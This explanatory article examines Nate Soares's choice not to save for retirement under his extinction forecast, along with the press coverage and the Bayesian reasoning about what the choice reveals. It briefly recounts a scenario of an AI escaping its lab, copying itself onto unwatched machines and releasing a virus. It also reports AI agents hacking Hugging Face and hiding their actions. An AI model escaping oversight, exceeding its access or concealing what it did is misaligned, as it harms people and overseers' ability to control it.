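# Nate Soares's decision not to save for retirement, and personal finance under short AI timelines

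## What did Nate Soares say about his retirement savings, and what does he forecast?

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), said in an interview that he does not save for retirement. In the same interview, he put the chance that humanity has less than ten years left above 50%. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to make advanced AI behave as its makers intend. In October 2026, Soares brought the problem of personal finance under short AI timelines to a wide public. The problem is how people should save, borrow and invest if they expect advanced AI to kill everyone soon, or to change the economy so much that ordinary financial planning stops making sense. An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when AI of a stated level will arrive, and a short one puts the arrival within about a decade.

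He was talking about a 401(k), a retirement account that US employers offer to their staff. A worker puts part of each paycheck into the account and invests it. The government taxes the money lightly but usually charges a penalty on withdrawals before age 59½. Many employers also pay a match, which is money they add in proportion to what the worker contributes. If an employer matches half of all contributions up to 6% of salary, a worker who earns $100,000 and contributes $6,000 receives another $3,000. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement*, includes the match in what a person in Soares's position gives up, though this applies only if the employer offers one.

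### The statements of 2026 and 2025

"I do not save for retirement right now," Soares told Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, on Thompson's podcast *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*. He said he still had his 401(k) from Google, but "I haven't contributed for a decade." Thompson asked whether he saw a greater than 50% chance that humans would not be around in ten years. "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point," Soares replied, adding that this was how it looked to him. The fullest written account is Gioino (2026), *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, an article for Fortune.

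Soares's contributions to his Google 401(k) would have ended when he left the company in 2014, whatever he believed about AI, because they come out of wages from the employer that runs the plan. It is more informative that, by his own description, he does not save for retirement in any form, since he could have used another employer's plan or opened an account of his own. The 50% figure is his estimate as of October 2026 ("at this point"). By then he had gone about ten years without saving for retirement, and Gioino does not report what odds he gave when he began.

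He had said much the same fourteen months before. Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an article in The Atlantic of August 21, 2025, reported that Soares set aside no money for his 401(k), and quoted his reason: "I just don't expect the world to be around." (Wong heard a similar rationale from Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit.)

Soares said in both 2025 and 2026 that he was not saving for retirement. In 2025 he gave the reason along with the choice. In 2026, at least as Gioino reports the exchange, he gave his forecast in answer to a separate question, and the word "because" comes from Gioino's headline. The 2025 remark has no number or date, but to "not expect" something normally means to think it less likely than not, and the natural date in a conversation about a pension is the age at which one would draw it, which could be decades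 away. The 2026 forecast includes a number and a much nearer date. This does not show that his forecast became gloomier in between, because someone who already thought in 2025 that humanity would probably be gone by 2036 could have said exactly what Soares said to Wong.

A third statement, which falls between the other two, comes from RNZ's *Could AI end up killing us?*, a New Zealand radio interview from October 2025. Soares thought it a good bet that a child born that day was more likely to die from something AI does than to finish high school. That implies a horizon of about eighteen years, or roughly 2043. This statement is also consistent with his forecast never having changed.

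### Who Soares is, and why he expects extinction

Soares worked as an engineer at Microsoft and Google before joining MIRI in 2014. He has since worked on AI alignment, the effort to ensure that advanced AI systems do what their designers intend. Jim Rutt, who interviewed him on a podcast, credits him with early work on value learning (how a machine might acquire human values), decision theory, and the incentives that could lead very capable systems to seek power. In 2025, he and MIRI cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. Soares told podcast host Yascha Mounk that the "it" in the title is artificial superintelligence, which is roughly AI that outperforms the best humans at every mental task.

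Soares argues that developers train modern AI systems rather than writing them line by line, and that training leaves the systems with drives nobody chose. In his conversation with Greenberg (2025), *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, he describes such systems as "grown" and not "crafted." A superintelligent system would pursue its drives very effectively, and humans who might shut it down or build a competitor would be obstacles. At present any AI still needs people to keep the power on and make the chips. Once it can run an automated economy, it no longer needs them, and it might then kill them deliberately, or they might die as machines reshape the planet for other purposes. As TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026) relays his view, such a system would be indifferent to whether people lived, rather than hateful, and he considers how it becomes self-sufficient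 more important than how it kills.

Soares says he is confident about the outcome but much less sure how it will come about. He compares this to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, the Norwegian grandmaster, where an ordinary player can be sure of losing without knowing which piece will give checkmate. In the book, he and Yudkowsky tell a story in which an AI escapes its laboratory, runs copies of itself on unwatched machines and eventually releases a virus. Soares told Thompson that a real escaped AI would probably be quicker.

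The comparison with Carlsen only works if the AI is playing against us, and other people who take advanced AI seriously dispute that it would be. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. One key disagreement was over how well AIs that vastly outnumber and outthink humans would treat us, and how much it matters that today's systems mostly seem pretty nice. Their niceness is some evidence about what training produces, but it is weaker evidence about Soares's scenario, because today's systems still depend on people and his argument concerns what happens once they don't. Today's systems also don't always behave well. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and many tried to hide what they had done. Soares told Thompson that the incident gave him hope, because it publicly illustrated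 parts of his argument without, as far as anyone knows, causing lasting harm.

### A forecast he is trying to defeat

"I don't think it's inevitable," Soares said of extinction, and he told Thompson that he does everything he can to stop it. He thinks a political decision would stop it. He wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI and leave narrower work alone; Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026) mentions cancer research and safer self-driving cars as his examples. In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, he had already argued that the United States, China and other countries should band together to prevent superintelligence. He went further with Thompson, saying that nations should treat a rogue superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear weapons, and that he could imagine favoring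 air strikes on data centers in Canada if the people running them had a real chance of building one. Asked what he would do with an unlimited budget, he said he would buy the chip supply chain and cut off the supply.

So the figure of more than 50% already accounts for the possibility that people act. The remaining probability must cover the cases in which governments halt the work, the technology takes longer than he expects, or he is wrong about the danger.

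His case for a halt does not depend on a probability of disaster that high. In *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025), from another podcast, The Great Simplification, he imagines an airplane without landing gear whose builders plan to make the gear in flight and think they have an 80% chance of succeeding. A 20% chance of disaster is enough to ground a plane, and Soares thinks the same holds for AI. The size of the probability matters for retirement savings in a way that it does not for the policy, because someone who gives humanity an 80% chance of survival still has to provide for old age.

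Soares adapted C. S. Lewis's advice on how to live in the meantime. In the 1948 essay "On Living in an Atomic Age," Lewis advised readers who feared the bomb to let it find them doing ordinary human things, such as playing tennis, rather than cowering. Soares wrote instead, "Let it find us lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties." Lewis was recommending normal life, which would include paying into a pension, under a threat that his readers could do little about. Soares agrees that people shouldn't cower, but he recommends working against the threat.

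### Three claims inside one number

A statement like "more than 50% that we don't have a decade" combines three claims that people can hold separately. The first is about when very powerful AI arrives, which is what "AI timeline" strictly means. The second is about whether such AI kills everyone. The third is about the date by which this happens, which depends on the first two and on how long the AI takes to act.

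For a fixed date the relation is simple. The chance that AI causes extinction by October 2036 equals the chance that someone builds superintelligence by then, multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone before the date, given that someone has built it:

P(extinction by 2036) = P(built by 2036) × P(extinction by 2036, given built by 2036)

The title of Soares's book concerns the second factor. He and Yudkowsky argue that a superintelligence built with today's methods would almost certainly end human life, and since Soares expects an escaped AI to act fast, the delay hardly matters. If the second factor is, for illustration, 95%, the first must be above about 53% for the product to exceed 50%. Most of the uncertainty in Soares's forecast is therefore about whether anyone will build a superintelligence in the next ten years, and the book's argument, even if convincing, does not give readers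 a reason to accept that date.

Informed people differ widely on the first factor alone. Erdil gave around a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo above 50%, that an intelligence explosion (a rapid run in which AI systems build ever better AI systems) would yield AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If full automation marks arrival, a person with Erdil's timeline could accept every step of Soares's argument and still put the chance of extinction by 2036 below one half.

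A person can have a short AI timeline without forecasting extinction. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that AI and robotics could make retirement savings irrelevant within 10 or 20 years by making everyone rich. Soares has a different reason for not saving. He told Thompson that he is "not really an AI job apocalypse guy" but "an AI kills all humans guy."

### Other people's numbers

The closest comparison is with Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over the risk of human extinction. *AISN #81*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, describes the surge of public attention that followed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Hubinger responded that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, though he judged the risk from current systems low.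 A 2025 figure from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, is often cited alongside such estimates, but it refers to a different event.

| Forecaster | Date of statement | Event | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | October 2026 | Humans are no longer around | October 2036 | More than 50% |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | More than 10% |
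| Hinton | 2025 | AI seizes control | No date given | 10% to 20% |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AIs more competent than any human expert | Before 2029 | More than 50% |
| Erdil | November 2026 | AIs more competent than any human expert | Before 2029 | About 20% |

Only the first two rows forecast extinction, and both look ten years ahead. Hinton's figure, which TechSpot sets beside Soares's, concerns a loss of control that humans might survive, and it has no date, so readers can't use it to judge whether to expect to reach 65. Reports of Hubinger's number omit some detail. The Tom's Hardware headline, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, keeps the "more than," while Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, gives a flat 10% and attaches the condition that proper safeguards are missing. That condition should make the forecast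 higher than one that allows for safeguards.

If the annual extinction risk (the chance that humanity goes extinct in a given year, if it has survived until then) is a constant r, the chance of surviving ten years is (1 − r)^10. A 50% chance of extinction over the decade therefore gives an annual risk of about 6.7%, and a 10% chance gives about 1.05%. Dividing the ten-year figures by ten gives a rough approximation. Both men stated only a lower bound, so the true gap between them could be wider or much narrower than these numbers suggest.

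Some critics reject such forecasts altogether. In the Futurism article *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*, Joe Wilkins (2026) dismisses Soares's forecast as alarmist and objects that there is no consensus that an AI apocalypse is even possible. Gold (2026) objects more carefully in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, an engineer's reply to Hubinger from a month earlier. Gold points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a track record of predicting one. When the head of alignment science at a leading company says "10%," most people hear an expert measurement, which Gold thinks is a mistake.

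Gold is right about the lack of a track record, and the point applies at least as much to Soares's 50% as to Hubinger's 10%. Each figure reflects how convincing its author finds a chain of arguments, not how often similar things have happened before, and two people who know the same facts can end up far apart. But that does not make the risk small, and people still have to decide whether to save. A worker who pays the full amount into a 401(k) each month is also acting on an estimate, usually unstated, of whether the world will last.

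## How did the press and other commentators respond?

Soares's remark about his 401(k) became a news story on October 27, 2026, and at least ten articles about it had appeared by November 5. Most of them draw on the same few sentences of the podcast. Several journalists used the remark to show how seriously a specialist takes the risk from AI. Futurism treated the remark as alarmism, and the financial site 24/7 Wall St. treated his decision as an expensive mistake for anyone who copies it.

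Futurism's *AI Death Cult* had already reported before the podcast that Soares had given up saving for retirement, citing his 2025 interview with The Atlantic. The podcast added a probability, a ten-year horizon and how long he had gone without saving. His audience had also grown by then. Gioino dates the wider interest to September 2026, when Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone before the end of the decade.

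### How the story spread

TechSpot, a technology news site, has the earliest time stamp of the ten, on the morning of October 27. It quoted Soares on his 401(k), reported that he feared extinction within a decade, and explained why he expects AI to kill people, but it left out his estimate of more than 50%. The only probability it gave was Hinton's older estimate of the chance that AI will seize control.

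IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026) followed that evening, about forty minutes before Gioino's article in Fortune. Gioino reported the exchange in which Soares gave his number, and also that Coxon had contacted Soares a day or two before resigning. Soares advised him to think about organizing his coworkers instead of quitting. "I'm super glad that he ignored my advice," Soares told Thompson.

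The Chinese financial news site Jinrongjie (金融界) covered the story the next day in its stock-market channel. Its three-paragraph item, *前谷歌工程师：估计AI十年内导致人类灭绝机率逾五成* (2026) ("Former Google engineer estimates a more than 50% chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years"), reported Soares's estimate, his ten years without retirement contributions and his call for a halt.

Tech Times UK cautioned that the estimate was Soares's own assessment, not an established scientific forecast. It also compared him with Elon Musk, who expects retirement savings to become irrelevant for the opposite reason. IBTimes UK then published a second version by a different reporter, *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years* (2026), with the 50% figure in the subheading.

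Futurism published Wilkins's article that afternoon in the United States. A day later, Esposito (2026) covered the story for the personal finance site Moneywise in *A former Google engineer is so sure AI will destroy humanity*. On November 2, Pujol (2026) repeated the contrast with Musk for French readers in *Je n’épargne pas pour ma retraite*. On November 5, Tiarsmith drew on the Fortune and Futurism articles for 24/7 Wall St. and added figures on retirement income.

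One claim became stronger as it passed between outlets. Wilkins wrote in Futurism that, "as critics have noted," there is no consensus that an AI apocalypse is even possible. He did not name the critics. Eight days later, Tiarsmith accurately quoted this as Futurism's pushback, but the summary at the top of Tiarsmith's article attributes the view to experts, saying that "experts see no consensus on that risk."

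This coverage contains little expert opinion. TechSpot, Gioino and 金融界 quote no economist, financial planner or other AI researcher on whether Soares's choice makes sense. The verdicts in Futurism and 24/7 Wall St. are the journalists' own.

### How well the headlines match what he said

The headlines rendered Soares's forecast and his savings habit as follows, with the French and Chinese ones in translation.

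| Article | Date (2026) | Headline on the forecast | Headline on the savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechSpot | October 27 | AI "could wipe out humanity within a decade" | "Stops saving" |
| IBTimes UK | October 27 | "Could wipe out humanity within 10 years" | "Halts retirement savings" |
| Gioino | October 27 | "AI kills all humans guy" | "Hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade" |
| 金融界 | October 28 | Chance of extinction within ten years is over 50% | Has stopped contributions |
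| Tech Times UK | October 28 | "Could wipe out humanity within a decade" | "Stops 401(k) contributions" |
| IBTimes UK | October 28 | "Could wipe out humanity within 10 years" | "He's stopped saving" |
| Wilkins | October 28 | "So sure we're all going to die" | "He's stopped saving" |
| Esposito | October 29 | "So sure AI will destroy humanity" | "He's stopped saving" |
| Pujol | November 2 | No longer believes in the future | "I do not save for my retirement" |
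| Tiarsmith | November 5 | "Afraid of AI risk" | "He stopped saving" |

Only the Chinese headline gives the probability. The four that use "could" are too weak, because they would also be true of someone who put the risk at 1%. "So sure" is too strong, because someone who puts the chance above 50% may still think it quite possible that humanity survives the decade, and Soares said in the same interview that extinction is not inevitable. Wilkins and Esposito both had the right figure. Wilkins wrote "more likely than not" in the first sentence, and the summary of Esposito's article gives the chance as "over 50%."

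The words "so sure" are partly excusable, because Soares is close to certain that a superintelligence would kill everyone. But he is much less sure that anyone will build one by 2036, and the headlines in Futurism and Moneywise present him as equally confident about the date. Gioino's opening sentence describes his confidence roughly accurately, saying that AI will "probably" kill everyone before retirement age.

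Eight of the ten headlines present the savings decision as either recent or undated. Gioino's headline gives the ten years, although the photo caption says that Soares has "stopped saving." Pujol's quotation keeps Soares's present tense.

The word "stopped" also suggests that Soares reached his forecast first and then gave up his pension. The text of the 金融界 article makes this explicit, attributing his ten years without contributions to what he expects AI to do in the next ten. But he made that choice around 2016, so he could not have based it on how things look in 2026. He may have had similar expectations then, but the podcast exchange does not establish that he did.

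### The choice as an illustration

TechSpot openly explained why the savings remark made a good story. It wrote that apocalyptic warnings about AI are "a dime a dozen" but hit harder when they come from an expert in the field, and that Soares's decision "suggests he expects the worst." Whether or not a savings habit can show what a person believes, the remark is an effective way to convey his forecast, because most readers have no feel for a 50% chance of extinction but know what it would mean to stop paying into a pension.

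The appeal to expertise needs some care, however. Soares has worked on AI alignment for about twelve years, so he has specialist knowledge of how AI systems might come to pursue goals that nobody intended. That gives him less authority on when someone will build a superintelligence, which is the main uncertainty in a ten-year forecast, and no particular authority on retirement planning.

Soares drew a different lesson for the public. He told Thompson that the answer is "to not build the thing that would kill everybody," and that "we could absolutely still stop this race." The pension example tends to work against that message, because readers learn from it how bad he thinks the odds are but not what would improve them. Pujol's headline, in which Soares no longer believes in the future, is the kind of reading that results. That reading is hard to reconcile with his career, which he spends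 trying to change that future, and with his view that governments could still do so.

Esposito's opening line, that Soares "thinks it's silly to save" for a future in which AI has killed everyone, is flawed in another way. Nobody would save for that future if they knew it was coming, but people must decide whether to save before they know. In the remarks that Gioino and TechSpot quote, Soares describes only his own practice and does not call other people's saving silly.

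### The charge of alarmism

Wilkins is the harshest of the ten. He calls Soares a "prolific doom-monger" whose routine is starting to "play on a loop," and says alarmist stories have brought Soares and Yudkowsky media appearances, book deals and access to politicians. The complaint about repetition is fair, because Futurism had covered the same habit the year before, but it is inconsistent with the article's headline, which presents the habit as news.

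Readers can't judge whether the alarm is justified from the suggestion that the two men profit from it. Profit is also a slightly weaker explanation for Soares's habit of not saving for retirement, because he says it began about nine years before the book came out.

Soares had partly addressed the lack of consensus in his 2025 conversation with The Great Simplification. He said that even the optimists put the chance that AI "kills us all" at around 10%, "and those are the ones building it." Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, fits that description, with a public estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Soares's claim is too sweeping, since some optimists would put the number far lower. Still, if people at AI companies give figures like this, the possibility has serious support, and a lack of full agreement is a weak reason to dismiss it.

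Wilkins has a stronger case when he adds "let alone probable." A 10% chance does not make extinction probable, and estimates a fifth as large as Soares's do not support his figure.

Wilkins also objects that such talk draws attention away from harms that AI is already doing without superintelligence. He lists a bombing that killed schoolchildren, scams against older people, and chatbots that he says have driven dozens of vulnerable users to suicide.

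This argument is about what deserves public attention, and it could be correct even if Soares's forecast is too. Soares does treat the nearer effects as secondary. He told Thompson that he was not an "AI job apocalypse guy," setting aside a danger that, according to Gioino, many people have so far cared about more. He does not address Wilkins's examples in the remarks Gioino reports, and his proposed remedy would address them only in part. He wants governments to halt further training of general-purpose systems like the chatbots on Wilkins's list, but the existing chatbots would stay in use.

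### The charge of a financial mistake

Tiarsmith is more sympathetic to Soares than the headline, an invitation to try living on the average retiree's check of $2,095 a month from Social Security, the US public pension. Tiarsmith grants that "his reasoning holds together," since a person who believes there will be no retirement has little reason to save for one. Tiarsmith finds the weakness in the premise, which is Soares's own estimate, and thinks readers who expect to be alive at 67 would be mistaken to copy him.

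Those readers would give up an employer match and tax advantages, and many would end up relying on Social Security. Tiarsmith puts the average benefit at about $2,170 a month in 2027, or roughly $26,000 a year. (The lower figure in the headline probably excludes the annual increase for inflation.) The article also warns that the program's trust funds are projected to run out in 2034. Wage taxes would still fund benefits after that, but at a lower level unless Congress acted.

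This warning is sound for the general reader but applies less well to Soares. He still has his 401(k) from Google, which can grow without new contributions, and Gioino does not report what other assets he has. Social Security benefits also rise with past earnings, so a former software engineer at Google and Microsoft would probably receive more than the average benefit.

None of these articles quotes Soares answering this criticism. The closest thing to a reply is the subheading of the first IBTimes UK article, which reports him as saying that his decision reflects a personal risk assessment, not a prediction that retirement savings will become worthless. Neither Gioino nor TechSpot quotes him saying anything similar. The statement is also hard to reconcile with his 2025 explanation that he did not expect the world to be around, in which case savings would be worthless. The subheading makes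 more sense if it means only that he is not advising other people.

Soares's stated forecast does not exactly match either the person in Tiarsmith's concession, who believes there will be no retirement, or the person in the warning, who expects to be alive at 67. "More than 50%" could mean 55% or 95%, and at 55% he would still have a 45% chance of reaching late 2036 and having to pay for the rest of his life.

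## Does not saving show that a person believes the forecast?

Several reporters treated Soares's remark about his 401(k) as a sign that he means what he says. Anyone can predict extinction without risking anything, but a person who gives up retirement savings will have less money in old age if the prediction fails, and so probably believes it. Economists call this revealed preference, which means inferring what people want or believe from what they choose.

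Not saving is evidence that a person believes the forecast, because few people would stop saving just to look convinced. Someone who privately expected to reach 70 would worry about having no savings by then, while someone who expects to die before that age loses little by spending the money now.

Still, not saving is an odd kind of sacrifice, because it leaves a person with more money to spend now and any cost comes decades later. Readers also know about the choice only because Soares described it, so evidence that was meant to be stronger than his stated beliefs also depends on his word. There is no particular reason to doubt him, and he told two interviewers the same thing fourteen months apart.

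### How much one choice can show

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the size of the inference. Let B mean that a person sincerely believes the forecast, and N that the person does not save:

P(B | N) / P(not B | N) = [P(B) / P(not B)] × [P(N | B) / P(N | not B)]

The last fraction compares the share of believers who don't save with the share of non-believers who don't. If the two shares are equal, the fraction is 1, and not saving is no evidence of whether a person believes the forecast.

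Suppose an observer starts out 50% confident that Soares is sincere. If 30% of believers and 5% of non-believers do not save, not saving is 6 times as common among believers, and the observer should move to about 86%. If 20% of non-believers do not save, it is only 1.5 times as common, and the observer should move to 60%. In that second case, an observer who was already 95% sure of Soares's sincerity, from everything else he has done, would only move to about 97%. These percentages are invented, but they show why the choice of non-believers matters. They should be similar to Soares in age, income and job, because many people fail to save for reasons unrelated to AI.

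Few people who call extinction likely seem to stop saving, though data on them is scarce. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% of the 1,770 American adults in an October 2025 YouGov survey thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Yet retirement saving rates have reached a record high in data from the investment company Fidelity, according to Knowledge at Wharton's undated podcast episode *Automatic enrollment, tax fears and the 401(k) surge*.

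That comparison is loose. The survey question, as SmarterArticles reports it, had no date, so a respondent could have been thinking of the next century. The title of the Wharton piece also indicates that many workers save because their employer enrolls them automatically, so saving, like not saving, may not reflect a decision.

### The opposite charge

People who warn of extinction but save normally face the opposite criticism, that their forecasts don't affect how they live. *You can't really bet on doom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom, who asked one such person whether he put money aside for retirement and for his children's education. The man avoided the questions. Bloom suspected that he didn't want to admit that his views "had no effect at all on how he lived his life." The economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have similarly challenged people with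 such forecasts to put money behind them.

If Soares's choice not to save is evidence that he believes the forecast, then saving must be evidence of disbelief, so Bloom has a point. But saving can be weaker evidence than not saving, and it is weak when most believers also save. In the first example above, 70% of believers and 95% of non-believers save, so learning that someone saves should lower an observer's confidence that the person believes the forecast only from 50% to about 42%.

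Soares reached a similar view as a child. In his autobiographical essay *On saving the world*, written while he worked at Google, he recalls wondering at age eight why the adults at his Catholic church did so little about what they professed. It didn't occur to him that they might not believe it, and he concluded that many people "hold beliefs they aren't willing to act upon." The essay also describes the years he spent trying to redesign government alongside "an otherwise normal life." He expected most of his friends to be surprised when they read about it, so someone who judged his beliefs by his daily conduct would have been wrong.

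Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, gives the most direct answer to Bloom. He considers it very likely that advanced AI would destroy everything of value if developers built it reasonably soon. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Mowshowitz (2023) agrees that when people say the world is definitely ending very soon, their words are not enough, and one should check whether they follow through. He argues that a lot of normal behavior still makes sense if they say that it might end and that nobody knows exactly when. He thinks critics often merge the two positions to score a point, and then conclude that they can ignore the risk because nobody will stake their life on it.

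A reader commenting on Ozy's article about coping with AI doom wrote that if he knew he had only a few years to live, he would concentrate on the work he cared about. Since he doesn't know that, he said, he still has to worry about finding a job that pays.

Soares's estimate of "more than 50%" falls between Mowshowitz's two cases, though by itself it is closer to "might." He could have kept paying into a pension without contradicting that estimate, which makes his choice harder to interpret. His confidence may be well above 50%, or something besides the forecast may have contributed to his decision.

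Mowshowitz also warns against making drastic choices to pass this kind of test. He writes that a really bad reason to burn your bridges is to "satisfy people who ask why ..." There is no sign that Soares stopped saving for that reason. But if the public treats an empty pension account as evidence that someone believes the forecast, some people will have a motive to empty theirs, and an empty account will then be weaker evidence of belief.

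### What else could explain the choice?

A choice depends on what a person wants as well as what they believe, and a single choice isn't enough to tell the two apart. One person might give a dollar at age 65 a quarter of the weight of a dollar today because they think they have only a 25% chance of living that long. Another might give it the same weight, and save the same amount, because they care little about their older self, even though they are sure of living that long.

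At least six things other than a forecast of extinction could explain why Soares doesn't save for retirement. His essay and Gioino's article contain some evidence on most of them.

| Explanation | Evidence about Soares |
|---|---|
| Lower pay at a nonprofit | He moved from Google to MIRI in 2014. Gioino does not report his salary. |
| Enough money already | He still has his Google 401(k), but its size is unreported. None of the three startups he describes made him rich: two failed, and he and his partners closed the other because ordinary jobs paid better. |
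| Expected help from family or friends | None either way. |
| Giving the money away | He wrote that he would have worked to earn money for the cause if that was the most he could do. Neither source reports actual donations. |
| Impatience | He spent about nine years on a distant political goal, which suggests patience, at least with projects. |
| Inertia | Once he had left Google, he only had to do nothing. |

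US nonprofits list their officers' pay in public tax filings, so readers can check Soares's salary at MIRI. His other assets and any private promises of support are harder to find out.

Soares's beliefs about AI could explain his lack of new retirement savings even if the direct cause was low pay or donations. He might have taken a pay cut to work on reducing the danger, or given his spare money to that work. In either case, he would be short of savings because he was trying to prevent a disaster, and he might still expect to grow old.

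Inertia is the hardest explanation to rule out. 金融界 reported that Soares did not stop because of a change in financial planning, but he does not say this in the remarks that Gioino quotes. In 2025 he told Wong that he didn't expect the world to be around. That counts against pure inertia, since he had a reason ready, but it is better evidence of why he still doesn't save than of why he stopped, because people can find a good reason for a habit that began by accident.

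### The habit is older than the forecast

Soares stopped contributing sometime between 2014, when he left Google, and about 2016, the date implied by his remark "I haven't contributed for a decade." He was already worried about AI by then. According to his essay, he agreed with MIRI's conclusions by July 2013. In *Taking the reins at MIRI* (2015), he recalls attending his first MIRI workshop that December and receiving a job offer soon after.

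Soares did not have a short AI timeline, however. In June 2015, days after he became MIRI's executive director, a reader of *I am Nate Soares, AMA!* (Soares, 2015) asked him when AI would arrive. He answered "Eventually," and added that predicting the future is hard. His 90% confidence interval, assuming no global catastrophe came first, was "maybe 5 to 80 years," or about 2020 to 2095, which he said meant that he didn't know.

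The relevant figure for his pension is the chance that AI would arrive before he could use the money. According to a wiki biography, *Nate Soares*, he graduated in 2011. If he was about 22 then, he will reach 59½, when penalty-free withdrawals usually begin, around 2049. His interval does not give a probability of AI arriving by then, but two simple assumptions about its shape allow a rough estimate. One spreads the 90% evenly across the 75 years, and the other uses a lognormal curve with a median of 20 years, which puts more weight on the early years.

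| Chance, seen from 2015, that AI arrives by | Evenly spread | Weighted toward early years |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About 11% | About 21% |
| 2049 | About 40% | About 74% |

These figures are for the arrival of AI, and the chance of extinction would be lower. But Soares also expected a fast takeoff, in which AI would rapidly improve itself once it could. When another reader asked about the probability that humanity, or a good successor species, would survive the next thousand years, he replied, "Not great." A person with these views could reasonably have doubted in 2015 that he would live to draw a pension. He is much less likely to have thought that humanity had a less than even chance of surviving another decade.

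So if a forecast led him to stop saving, it was an earlier and probably vaguer one, though the change of job may have been reason enough. The forecast of October 2026 could explain why he hasn't started again. When he told Thompson that he does not save "right now," he was closer to explaining that than why he stopped.

### Is a career better evidence?

Soares's career is easier to verify than his savings, and he gave something up for it at the time. He left an engineering job at Google for a small research nonprofit, where he has stayed for twelve years. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was similarly an immediate loss, whether or not his warning proves correct.

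Career choices also have explanations other than belief in the forecast. Soares writes in his essay that he had wanted to save the world since he was fourteen, long before he took AI risk seriously, and that studying for MIRI's kind of research was "joyfully easy" compared with trying to persuade everyone of his political ideas. He would have taken a well-paid job and donated the money if that had been the best he could do, but the idea scared him. His move was less of a sacrifice because he badly wanted to do the work.

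Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, in 2026 and announced just afterward that he would give up mathematical research for AI safety. He was very worried that AI could kill everyone, but he also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed (Gowers, 2026, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*).

Gowers also shows why someone's career is weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is. He calculates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That would be worth a career whether someone put the risk at 5% or 50%. Gowers was less worried than Tsimerman, but he joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new safety institute because he didn't know how worried he ought to be.

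A career like Soares's is better evidence that a person takes the danger seriously than whether they save for retirement. Saving is more closely connected to *when* they expect disaster, but even that connection is loose. Someone in Soares's position who was sure the world would end in 2045 would have as little use for a pension as someone who was sure it would end in 2030.

### A sincere forecaster can still be wrong

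The case for sincerity can be made without the 401(k). In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, a response to Coxon's resignation, Goedecke points out that Yudkowsky has published papers since at least 2008 saying that superintelligent AI could destroy all human life. Goedecke thinks that people who have spelled out the same belief for two decades have earned "the right to be treated as sincere."

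Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, makes a similar argument about the heads of AI companies. He says they gave the same warnings about AI before they had companies to promote. He is replying to cynics who suspect them of using the warnings to advertise their products' power, distract the public from nearer harms or win rules that shut out competitors. The advertising theory fits Soares even less well, since he runs a nonprofit and wants governments to stop the companies' work.

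Neither argument shows that the forecast is correct. Goedecke believes the worriers are sincere but still finds their scenario, on balance, too silly to believe. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, also presumes they are sincere and declines to judge whether they are right. He objects to the tone, saying that Hubinger reported a chance of human extinction as if it were "a fun little factoid."

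People also mistake doubts about a forecast for doubts about whether the forecaster believes it. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which the political scientist Ian Bremmer replied to Coxon that it was surprising to reach "such a definitive conclusion after six weeks on the job." Bremmer was questioning Coxon's expertise, which is a reason to doubt the conclusion but not to doubt that Coxon believes it.

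Whether it is sensible for a believer not to save is a separate question. Mowshowitz advises worried people to keep saving most of what they otherwise would, partly because a normal future could still happen and partly because assets may be useful in a strange one. A commenter called Ustice made the first point in a LessWrong discussion started by Annapurna (2026), *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, arguing that even someone who thinks death within two years is 80% likely should prepare to survive, "because in that case you have your whole life ahead of you." By this standard, Soares could be sincere, and even right about the odds, and still be saving too little.

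People can also make real sacrifices for a belief that turns out to be wrong. Mowshowitz recalls an earlier episode, part of which he witnessed, in which people made drastic choices because of beliefs that made little physical sense. He thinks they had mostly picked up the beliefs from one another, and he asks readers who are worried about AI to consider whether the same thing is happening to them. The followers of Harold Camping, a radio preacher who announced that Judgment Day would fall in May 2011, also sincerely believed a prediction that was wrong.

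## Did earlier people who expected the end of the world save less?

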